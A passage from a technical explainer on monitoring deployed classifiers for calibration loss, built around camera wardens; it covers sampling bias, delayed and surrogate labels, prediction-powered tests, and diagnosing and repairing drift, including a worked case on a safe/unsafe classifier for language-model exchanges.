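Another approach is to request labels only when the inputs or confidence scores look unusual. Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022) proved in *MLDEMON* that no such policy can guarantee a useful limit on the monitoring error, because accuracy can fall without a visible change in the inputs. In their tests on eight data streams, this approach usually did better than labelling on a fixed schedule, but sometimes did much worse.

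Their own policy, MLDEMON, labels more often when inputs look unusual but also sets a maximum gap between labels. It gave a better tradeoff between labelling cost and monitoring error than either alternative. Its theoretical guarantee assumes the data change slowly, so it doesn't cover the sudden arrival of a new subtype, but a minimum labelling rate is useful in that case too.

### Outcomes that arrive without an audit

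Some outcomes reach the wardens without an audit, such as when visitors complain about vehicles that the cameras missed. Suppose 1,000 images have a vehicle probability of 0.1 and 100 of them show vehicles, so the classifier is calibrated. If visitors report 20 of these vehicles and nobody reports an animal, all 20 collected outcomes are vehicles. Each one adds 0.916 to the scale-down chart, which passes a limit of 6.2 at the seventh report. Weights cannot correct this, because the animal images had no chance of entering the sample. Complaints are a good reason to look at more photographs, but the wardens should keep them out of the chart.

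Rangers also report what they find, but if the wardens send them out only when the vehicle probability exceeds 0.2, the reports cover only those predictions. Planes that the classifier labels as animals, with a vehicle probability of 0.05, never appear in them. *Designing monitoring strategies* describes the same problem in medicine, called verification bias, where the result of a diagnostic test influences whether a patient gets the biopsy that would show if the test was right.

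Treatment can prevent the predicted event and make a correct prediction look too high. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* gives the example of a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Suppose the model correctly predicts that each of 100 patients has a 60% risk without a follow-up appointment. Doctors give appointments to 80 of them, which halves their risk to 30%. About 24 of these patients and 12 of the other 20 return, so the observed rate is about 36%.

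In the paper's simulations, a chart that ignored this effect was the fastest to raise an alarm when risks rose for all patients, but only because apparent performance had already dropped when doctors began to follow the model. In other settings it was among the slowest.

Inverse-probability weights help here too, with $\pi$ now the chance that a patient receives a given treatment. A hospital knows these chances if it assigns treatment at random. Otherwise it has to estimate them from a period of observation before monitoring starts. A more accurate model can make weighting harder. If doctors always follow the model, some patients have no chance of receiving one of the treatments, and weighting cannot make up for the missing outcomes. The overconfidence chart does not need the weights, but without random assignment it still assumes that the recorded patient data capture everything that affects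 both treatment and outcome.

### Late labels

Delay biases the sample only when some outcomes become known sooner than others. Suppose a hospital monitors deaths within 30 days of surgery with Steiner and colleagues' chart, which adds 0.60 for the death of a patient with a 10% risk and subtracts 0.095 for survival. In the first month, it operates on 100 such patients. It learns of each death at once but can confirm a survival only after 30 days. If it enters outcomes as they become known, the chart receives only deaths that month and passes its limit of 4.5 at the eighth death, even though the model predicted ten. To avoid this, the hospital should enter each patient's outcome exactly 30 days after surgery.

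The wardens could make a similar mistake. They can label a clear photograph of a truck in seconds but may set aside a distant object with wings for an expert. If the chart uses only the quick labels, it leaves out the images most likely to show something new. One solution is to enter labels in the order the photographs were taken and wait for any that are missing.

Waiting for labels also lengthens the detection delay. If the cameras take 200 photographs a day, collecting 660 takes a little over three days. If each label arrives a week after its photograph, the cameras take another 1,400 photographs before the alarm. Doubling the labelling rate to 10% would cut the delay by about 330 photographs, while labelling photographs after three days instead of seven would cut it by 800.

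### Surrogate labels with a correction

A surrogate label comes from a model instead of a person or a measured outcome. Surrogate labels are cheap enough to collect for every image, but they can be wrong in a consistent direction. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) gives an example with 568 conversations between users and AI assistants. Experts labelled the assistant's behaviour a security risk in about 53% of the conversations, while a language model labelled it a risk in about 66%. Collecting more labels from the model would not remove this error.

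Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of true labels to correct the surrogates. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add this correction to Podkopaev and Ramdas's loss-tracking test. At each time step, they have $n$ labelled and $N$ unlabelled cases. Let $\ell(y)$ be the classifier's loss on a case if the correct label is $y$, and let $\tilde y$ be the surrogate label. They estimate the average loss as

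$$\hat R = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} \ell(\tilde y) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} \ell(y) \;-\; \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} \ell(\tilde y),$$

where $\eta$ controls how much the estimate relies on the surrogates. With $\eta = 0$, it is the ordinary average over the labelled cases.

Suppose the wardens have 1,000 unlabelled and 50 labelled images, and the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Judged against the surrogate labels, the classifier is wrong on 10% of the unlabelled images and 8% of the labelled ones. Judged against the true labels, it is wrong on 14% of the labelled ones. With $\eta = 1$, the estimate is 0.10 + 0.14 − 0.08 = 0.16. This is higher than 14% because, judging by the surrogate labels, the labelled images seem to happen to be slightly easier than the rest.

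The estimate is correct on average no matter how bad the surrogate labels are, because their errors affect the first and last terms equally and cancel. The errors cancel only if the labelled and unlabelled images come from the same distribution, so the wardens still have to choose the audit sample at random. The rest of the test is unchanged.

Accurate surrogate labels make the estimate less noisy. If the true error rate is 14%, the variance of the loss for one image is about 0.12. If the surrogate labels give the wrong loss for 5% of images, with errors equally common in both directions, the difference between the true and surrogate losses has a variance of only 0.05. With plenty of unlabelled images, each true label is then worth about 2.4 true labels used without surrogates. In a simulation by Merad and colleagues with a correlation of 0.9 between surrogate and true labels, 500 true labels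 combined with 1,000 surrogate-labelled cases were worth about 1,100 true labels alone.

Zhang and colleagues' image test used CIFAR-10 with increasing noise. Each time step had one labelled and 15 unlabelled images, and a larger network trained on the same dataset supplied the surrogate labels. The average loss passed the permitted level at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised its alarm at about step 760, and the monitor that used only true labels did so at about step 800. A monitor without labels raised no alarm during the test.

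The classifier's own predictions can also serve as surrogate labels, but they can't be used to count errors because they would always match the predictions being checked. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a version of the Brier score, which also depends on confidence. The alarm came at about step 760, compared with 790 for true labels alone.

In a second test, they monitored a small language model that answered questions, and introduced harder questions at step 200. The average loss passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with surrogate labels and 530 without them. They then compared several models as sources of surrogate labels, both with $\eta$ fixed at 1 and with it adjusted to how well the surrogates had recently matched the true labels.

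| Source of surrogate labels | Mean step of the alarm, fixed $\eta$ | Mean step of the alarm, adjusted $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With a fixed $\eta$, the weakest model was hardly better than no surrogate, while GPT-4.1 brought the alarm forward by about 70 steps. Today's models are much stronger and would probably shorten the delay further. But in the image test, the surrogate cut only about 40 steps from a delay of 200. The default settings also allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is high when an alarm can lead to withdrawing a classifier.

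Like the test it extends, this monitor tracks loss rather than calibration and is slow to detect changes that happen late. The corrected Brier loss described earlier would help only with the first problem.

A new subtype is likely to make the surrogates worse. Suppose the error rate rises from 5% to 15% because birds arrive, and the surrogate model also mistakes those birds for vehicles. It finds errors in 5% of images, labelled or not. With $\eta = 1$, the estimate is 0.05 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.15, which is correct, but all the evidence about the birds comes from the true labels. Detection is therefore slower than with good surrogates, though the limit on false alarms still holds. $\eta$ also adjusts with a lag, since Zhang and colleagues base the adjustment on the latest 60 steps. The wardens should prefer a surrogate model trained on different and broader data, because one trained on the same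 subtypes will probably share the classifier's mistakes.

### Betting with surrogate labels

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, apply the same correction to the gambler's bets. This lets the wardens test calibration directly. Let $e(y)$ be the factor by which the gambler's money changes if the outcome is $y$, and let $\pi$ be the chance that the image gets a true label. If it doesn't get one, the gambler uses the factor for the surrogate label, $e(\tilde y)$. If it does, the factor is

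$$e(\tilde y) + \frac{e(y) - e(\tilde y)}{\pi}.$$

This averages to $e(y)$ over the decision whether to label, so the game stays fair. The chance $\pi$ can depend on anything visible in the image and on past results, so this test works with the day and night labelling rates from earlier without a simulated limit.

The gambler must bet cautiously when the labelling rate is low, because the factors cannot be negative. If the original factors lie between $a$ and $b$, the labelling rate $\pi$ must be at least $1 - a/b$. The bet at a prediction of 0.9 had factors of 0.833 for a vehicle and 2.5 for an animal, so the wardens would have to label at least two thirds of the images. To label only 5%, they can bring the factors closer to 1, at 0.995 and 1.047, by betting about 3% of the money.

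If the true rate falls to 0.75, the typical number of images before the gambler's money grows from 1 to 20 euros depends on the surrogate:

| Method, with 5% of images labelled | Images | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate labels that are always right | 400 | 20 |
| True labels alone, with the original bets | 650 | 32 |
| Surrogate model that calls every image a vehicle | 800 | 40 |

The last row roughly shows what happens when the surrogate model mistakes birds for trucks. These mistakes slow detection but don't make false alarms more likely. In practice, the bets have to be slightly smaller than in this example, because at exactly the minimum labelling rate, the gambler would lose all their money if a single vehicle that the surrogate had called an animal received a true label.

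Csillag and colleagues tried the prediction-powered test on a model that predicts forest cover type, using true labels for about 0.5% of cases. A second model, retrained whenever a new label arrived, predicted whether the first one was wrong. When they gradually corrupted the data, the prediction-powered test raised an alarm much sooner than a test that used the same true labels alone. A test that treated the second model's predictions as true raised an alarm before the error rate had passed the permitted level. In a separate experiment with an abrupt change, the prediction-powered test detected the change, but the test that used true labels alone did not.

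The surrogate model can be retrained during monitoring as long as each prediction uses only earlier data. This could help with new subtypes, because the model can start to recognise birds after the wardens have labelled a few.

### Choosing cases for labelling

The wardens can also choose cases so that each true label reveals more. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, estimate a classifier's error rate from one batch at a time. They divide the batch into groups, for example by predicted class, and give each group labels in proportion to its size. Within each group, they pick uncertain cases more often. If $w_j$ is group $j$'s share of the batch, $n_j$ its number of labels, and $z_i = 1$ for an error, the estimate is

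$$\hat\varepsilon = \sum_j w_j\,\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i \in j} z_i\,\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $q_i$ is the probability of picking case $i$ in a draw from its group and $p_i$ is what that probability would be if all cases in the group were equally likely.

The table gives the efficiency of each method relative to random sampling. An efficiency of 9 means that a random sample would need about nine times as many labels for the same precision.

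| Dataset | Error rate | Labels | Groups only | Uncertainty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.0% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Company data | 0.4% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Breast cancer | 2.5% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 18.9% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.8% | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |

The gains are largest when errors are rare and the classifier is uncertain about most of them. The classifier makes only one error on average among 100 random MNIST images, so nearly all the labels confirm correct answers. Combining the two methods doesn't always help. With 80 labels on another set of digits, picking by uncertainty alone had an efficiency of 3.44, compared with 2.20 for the combination.

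A new subtype can reverse the gain from oversampling uncertain images. Suppose a classifier is uncertain about 20% of images, with an error rate of 10%, and confident about the rest, with an error rate of 0.5%. Splitting 100 labels equally between the two groups is 1.7 times as efficient as random sampling. If a new subtype raises the error rate on confident images to 5.5%, the same split is only 0.8 times as efficient. The estimate is still right on average, but the most important errors are now in the group with fewer labels per image. Labels on confident predictions are more useful for the scale-down chart even without a new subtype, so an audit that is ideal for estimating the error rate can be poor for monitoring calibration.

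*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average of the labels that people would give. Language models supply cheap judgments on every case, and people audit a sample by labeling it themselves. The chance of auditing a case is proportional to how much the human label varies among cases that look alike to the models. The method learns this variation from earlier audits and never lets the chance fall below a fixed minimum. Weights correct for the unequal chances, and a betting test provides an interval for the average that stays valid however often someone checks it.

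They applied the method to Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, and measured how often a language model agreed with those choices. The method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 percentage points wide, while the best earlier method needed about 1,100. In a simulation, the learned auditing rule by itself used about 10% fewer labels than uniform auditing. Auditing cases where the models were uncertain was no better than uniform auditing, and auditing cases where they disagreed with one another was clearly worse.

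Gao and colleagues assume that the population doesn't change, so their method measures a stable rate and cannot by itself detect a new subtype. But it gives every image a minimum chance of being audited, and the wardens can combine this with a novelty score. Suppose 100 of the next 10,000 images show new subtypes, and a score flags 14% of these and 5% of the others. A uniform audit with 500 labels would include about five images of new subtypes. Labelling half of the flagged images and 2.6% of the rest would use about as many labels and include about nine. If the score depends only on the predicted probability, as low confidence does, the chart needs no weights. If it uses other features of the image, each labelled image that wasn't flagged has to count about 19 times as much as a flagged one, unless the wardens have recalibrated the two groups separately.

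## From alarm to diagnosis and repair

After an alarm, the wardens know that outcomes no longer match the predicted probabilities, but not why. A new subtype is only one possible cause, and each cause needs a different repair. Franck and colleagues recommend asking domain experts whether someone updated the model without recalibrating it, whether the weather, season or time of day differs from the training images, and whether new kinds of object have appeared.

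### Dating the change

If the wardens know roughly when calibration failed, they can compare that date with their records of software updates, camera replacements and weather. The usual estimate of the date from a CUSUM chart is the last time the statistic was zero, because summing the scores from that point gives the strongest evidence of a change.

This estimate can be off by a dozen labels or more. Suppose every prediction is 0.9, the true rate falls to 0.75, and the statistic is at zero when the change occurs. The last zero comes on average about 12 labelled images after the change, because early runs of vehicles keep returning the statistic to zero. If the statistic was already above zero by chance, the last zero may come before the change. If 5% of photographs are labelled, an error of 12 labels corresponds to about 240 photographs.

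*Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025) gives a set of possible dates for the change rather than a single date. If the alarm is not false, the set contains the true date with at least a chosen probability, whichever monitor raised the alarm. Earlier methods worked only for the CUSUM and assumed that the distributions before and after the change were known exactly. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) does not require either distribution to be known.

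PITMonitor estimates the date of a change by measuring, for each candidate date, how far the later ranks depart from uniform. When the change affected all inputs, Farran found a mean error of 1.2 cases if it was abrupt and 6.8 if it was gradual. For the local change that expanded in steps, the mean error was 1,839 cases. In a separate check with three phases of increasing drift, the estimate was closer to the strongest phase than to the first in 9,629 of 10,000 streams. If a subtype spreads slowly, the estimated date is probably when the subtype became common, so the wardens should search earlier photographs for its first appearance.

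### Refitting delta and gamma

The next step is to refit the LLO function to labelled images taken since the estimated date. A $\delta$ different from 1 points to a shift in the event rate, and a $\gamma$ below 1 points to overconfidence.

The fit needs a range of predictions. If every prediction is 0.9 and the true rate is 0.75, then $\delta = 1$ with $\gamma = 1/2$ fits perfectly, but so does $\delta = 1/3$ with $\gamma = 1$. The fit also needs more labels than the alarm did. Suppose half the predictions are 0.9, with a true rate of 0.75, and half are 0.1, with a true rate of 0.25. With 50 labels, the 95% interval for $\gamma$ runs from about 0.2 to 0.8, and the interval for $\delta$ from about 0.5 to 1.9. With 400 labels, the intervals narrow to about 0.4–0.6 and 0.8–1.25.

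The wardens should get these labels from a fresh random sample of the stored photographs taken since the estimated date. The labels that triggered the alarm exaggerate the problem, because the chart signals when results happen to be especially bad. If both parameters are near 1 when estimated from the fresh labels, the alarm was probably false or the problem has passed.

Even a precise fit does not identify the cause, so the wardens have to combine it with other checks:

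| Cause | What the refit tends to show | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles become more or less common | $\delta$ changes, $\gamma$ stays near 1 | Each class gets the same spread of scores as before |
| Software or camera change | Any pattern | The date matches a change in the records, and the old software gives different scores on the same images |
| New mix of known subtypes | Any pattern | Reweighting old labelled images reproduces the error |
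| New subtype | Often $\gamma$ below 1, sometimes with a change in $\delta$ | Without the unfamiliar objects, the remaining images are calibrated |

### Separating level from slope

Xu developed a way to test the scale of the predictions without having to know the shift. When mortgage rates fall, more borrowers refinance and repay early, so a model that predicts early repayment will underestimate the total. It may still be right about how strongly its scores are related to repayment. Xu describes the two parts with an intercept $\alpha$, the level, and a slope $\beta$:

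$$\log\frac{\Pr(Y=1)}{\Pr(Y=0)} = \alpha + \beta \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This is the LLO function on the log-odds scale, with $\alpha = \log\delta$ and $\beta = \gamma$.

The method takes the number of repayments in a month as given and asks only which loans they were. Let $T$ be the sum of the predicted log-odds of the loans that were repaid. If $m$ loans were repaid, the probability that it was this particular set is

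$$\frac{e^{\beta T}}{\sum_{A} e^{\beta T_A}},$$

where the sum covers every possible set $A$ of $m$ loans. The level multiplies the probability of every such set by the same factor, $e^{m\alpha}$, so it cancels.

For example, suppose the classifier gives two photographs vehicle probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, or odds of 4 and 1, and exactly one of them shows a vehicle. If the predictions are calibrated, the probability that it is the first is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If all odds double, the probability is 8/(8 + 2), still 0.8. If instead $\beta$ falls to 1/2, the odds become 2 and 1, and the probability drops to 0.67.

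Xu applied the method to 1.3 million American mortgages, comparing a model retrained every January with models left unchanged. The retrained model's AUC varied from month to month. Simulations with a constant slope reproduced 78% of that variance in 2004–2015 and 70% in 2016–2025, though the 95% intervals were wide (57–100% and 48–100%). Most of the apparent changes in the model's ability to rank loans therefore did not require a change in slope.

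In the later period, the level monitor raised an alarm in January 2018 for both the retrained model and one frozen in 2015. The main slope test raised no alarm for either model, but the separate monitor for changes in slope signalled a fall for the frozen model in April 2018, so the evidence that only the level had changed is mixed. Xu advises recalibrating the intercept after a level alarm and reviewing the relationship between scores and outcomes after a slope alarm.

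Ignoring the level makes detection less sensitive. In simulations, one of Xu's slope monitors took a median of 45 months to detect a fall in slope from 1 to 0.55, while a CUSUM took 16 months. But when only the level changed, the CUSUM raised an alarm in 81% of runs and the slope monitor in none. A team that can investigate each alarm may prefer the CUSUM and check afterwards whether the level, the slope or both changed.

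Retraining can also trigger a slope alarm. The retrained model's first slope alarm, in January 2005, coincided with its first retraining after monitoring began. The wardens cannot rule out a new subtype when they get a level alarm, because the number of vehicles exceeds the prediction both when the classifier mistakes planes for animals and when traffic increases.

### Finding the objects responsible

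The wardens can group the misclassified photographs by visual similarity to find out whether one kind of object accounts for the errors. *VISLIX* (2025) does this with numerical descriptions of each object and its surroundings, and sets isolated errors aside as noise. The surroundings can explain a mistake, as when a model misidentified barrels because they were in a motorcycle sidecar. *CB-SLICE* (2026) found groups of errors that mostly shared a single known cause. In practice nobody knows the true groups, as *HiBug2* (2025) points out, so a person still has to judge whether a group makes sense.

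The reserve's own classifier is a poor source of these numerical descriptions because training on coarse labels merges subtypes. A network pretrained on many fine classes is more likely to place birds and trucks in different groups.

One kind of object may produce many errors only because it is common. The wardens should therefore find all recent labelled photographs of that kind and refit $\delta$ and $\gamma$ without them. They should leave out the correctly classified photographs too, because removing only the errors would make any classifier look better. If both parameters return to about 1, that kind of object accounts for the loss of calibration.

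Singh and colleagues automate a similar search for data with named variables, such as patient records. Their method looks for a subgroup with an unacceptable loss of performance, then tests which variables' changes explain that loss. In their experiments on real data, repairs aimed at these subgroups reduced the loss.

### Choosing a repair

*What Changed?* (2026) matches repairs to causes. If the relationship between inputs and labels has changed, the analyst should retrain the classifier. If only the mix of inputs has changed, reweighting or recalibration is enough. If old and new inputs barely overlap, the analyst needs new data. A new subtype is mainly the last case, since a plane is still a vehicle but the wardens have no old images of one.

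Recalibrating on recent images is the quickest repair, but Franck and colleagues advise against doing so before finding the cause. Suppose again that new subtypes make up a fifth of the images given 0.9 and lower the event rate there to 0.80. Recalibration changes 0.9 to 0.8. This restores calibration overall and the chart stops signaling, but 0.8 is too low for the known subtypes and twice the true rate of 0.4 for the new ones. If the number of images of new subtypes then doubles, the event rate for the whole group falls to 0.73, and if they disappear it returns to 0.90.

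When only the level has changed, recalibration works well and adjusting $\delta$ alone is enough. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a detector that also identifies recent stable data for recalibration. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes recalibrating after moderate changes that distort only the probabilities, and retraining after severe changes that damage the ranking. But a rare new subtype may hardly affect the AUC of the whole stream, even if the classifier ranks images of that subtype badly.

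A separate correction for the new subtypes would do much better. Su and colleagues fitted a temperature on labelled images of the new subtypes, which reduced their ECE to between 2 and 5 percentage points. The fitted temperature was between 2 and 3, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 for known subtypes. Applying the higher temperature to known subtypes raised their ECE to about 10 points, so using this correction requires knowing which images are new. Xu found the same conflict between groups of loans. One frozen model had a slope of 0.73 on the newest loans and 1.20 on the oldest, and a shared correction that brought the first to 1 would raise the second to 1.64.

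Before the alarm, the wardens have only weak novelty scores to pick out new subtypes. Afterwards they have labelled examples, so they can train a second model to recognise flying objects and correct the classifier's confidence on those images separately. But the ranking of right and wrong answers by confidence stays damaged. If the classifier calls a bird a vehicle with a confidence of 0.95 and a truck a vehicle with 0.80, the wrong answer ranks above the right one at any temperature.

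Su and colleagues measured this damage by ranking decisions by confidence, calculating the error rate among those accepted at each cutoff, and averaging the rates. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-25, the average was 1.1% on known subtypes and 19.6% on new ones. Part of the increase comes from lower accuracy on the new subtypes.

Human review is the safest immediate measure. If objects against the sky cause most of the errors, the wardens can check those photographs themselves and leave the rest to the classifier. They have to keep checking for as long as the problem lasts, and they will miss any new objects outside the selected group.

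Retraining with the new subtype is the only one of these repairs that can teach the classifier to tell planes from birds. It takes more labels and time, and it changes the scores for every image, so the wardens have to recalibrate on separate images afterwards. They should then restart the monitor from zero and check calibration on known and new subtypes separately. If a tenth of the stream belongs to the new subtype, a random check of 300 images includes only about 30 such images. If all 30 had a prediction of 0.9, the observed rate among them would typically be off by 5 or 6 percentage points by chance.

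### A worked case

*Regime-Conditional Verification* tested a full cycle of alarm, repair and checking on a classifier that labels exchanges with a language model as safe or unsafe. Two small add-on models, one for "safe" decisions and one for "unsafe" ones, use the classifier's internal state to estimate the chance that each decision is wrong. The system reverses decisions that are probably wrong. It also raises an alarm when high estimated chances of error become more common, and it needs no labels to do this.

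The researchers withheld ten categories of harmful content from the add-on models' training and introduced them one at a time. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at the point when the new category made up a median of 11.5% of the stream. It also raised a false alarm on 14 of 90 streams that had no change. A simpler monitor that compared the distributions of the classifier's scores also detected every change, at a median of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms.

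After an alarm, the researchers obtained 300 labels, using some to refit the add-on models and the others to calibrate them. They kept another 300 labels to check the repair. They accepted it if the share of unsafe items caught was at most 5 percentage points below its earlier value and the share of safe items blocked was at most 5 points above its earlier value. If the repair failed, they could add another 300 labels up to three times before retraining the classifier itself.

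The repair passed in 79 of 100 cases, 64 of them at the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600, including those for checking. But the share of unsafe items caught rose after the update in only 44 of those 79 cases, and the median gain was 1.4 points. Some of the systems would probably have passed without an update.

The 300-label check was also imprecise, because the measured share of unsafe items caught had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, about as large as the 5-point tolerance. The researchers retrained the classifier in only one case, after the system had failed this check. In that case, a version with refitted add-on models and no retraining passed on a larger set of 2,820 items, catching 78.4% of unsafe items, compared with 79.2% after retraining.

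Restarting the monitor after each repair created another problem, which was that it sometimes missed a later category. The researchers added each repaired category to the monitor's baseline for normal traffic and then introduced the next one. Two of the five sequences ended with a category that raised no alarm, after earlier categories made up 42% of normal traffic in one sequence and 54% in the other. Without an alarm there was no audit, so nobody could tell whether the new category was harmless. This is another reason for the wardens to keep labelling a random sample after every restart.
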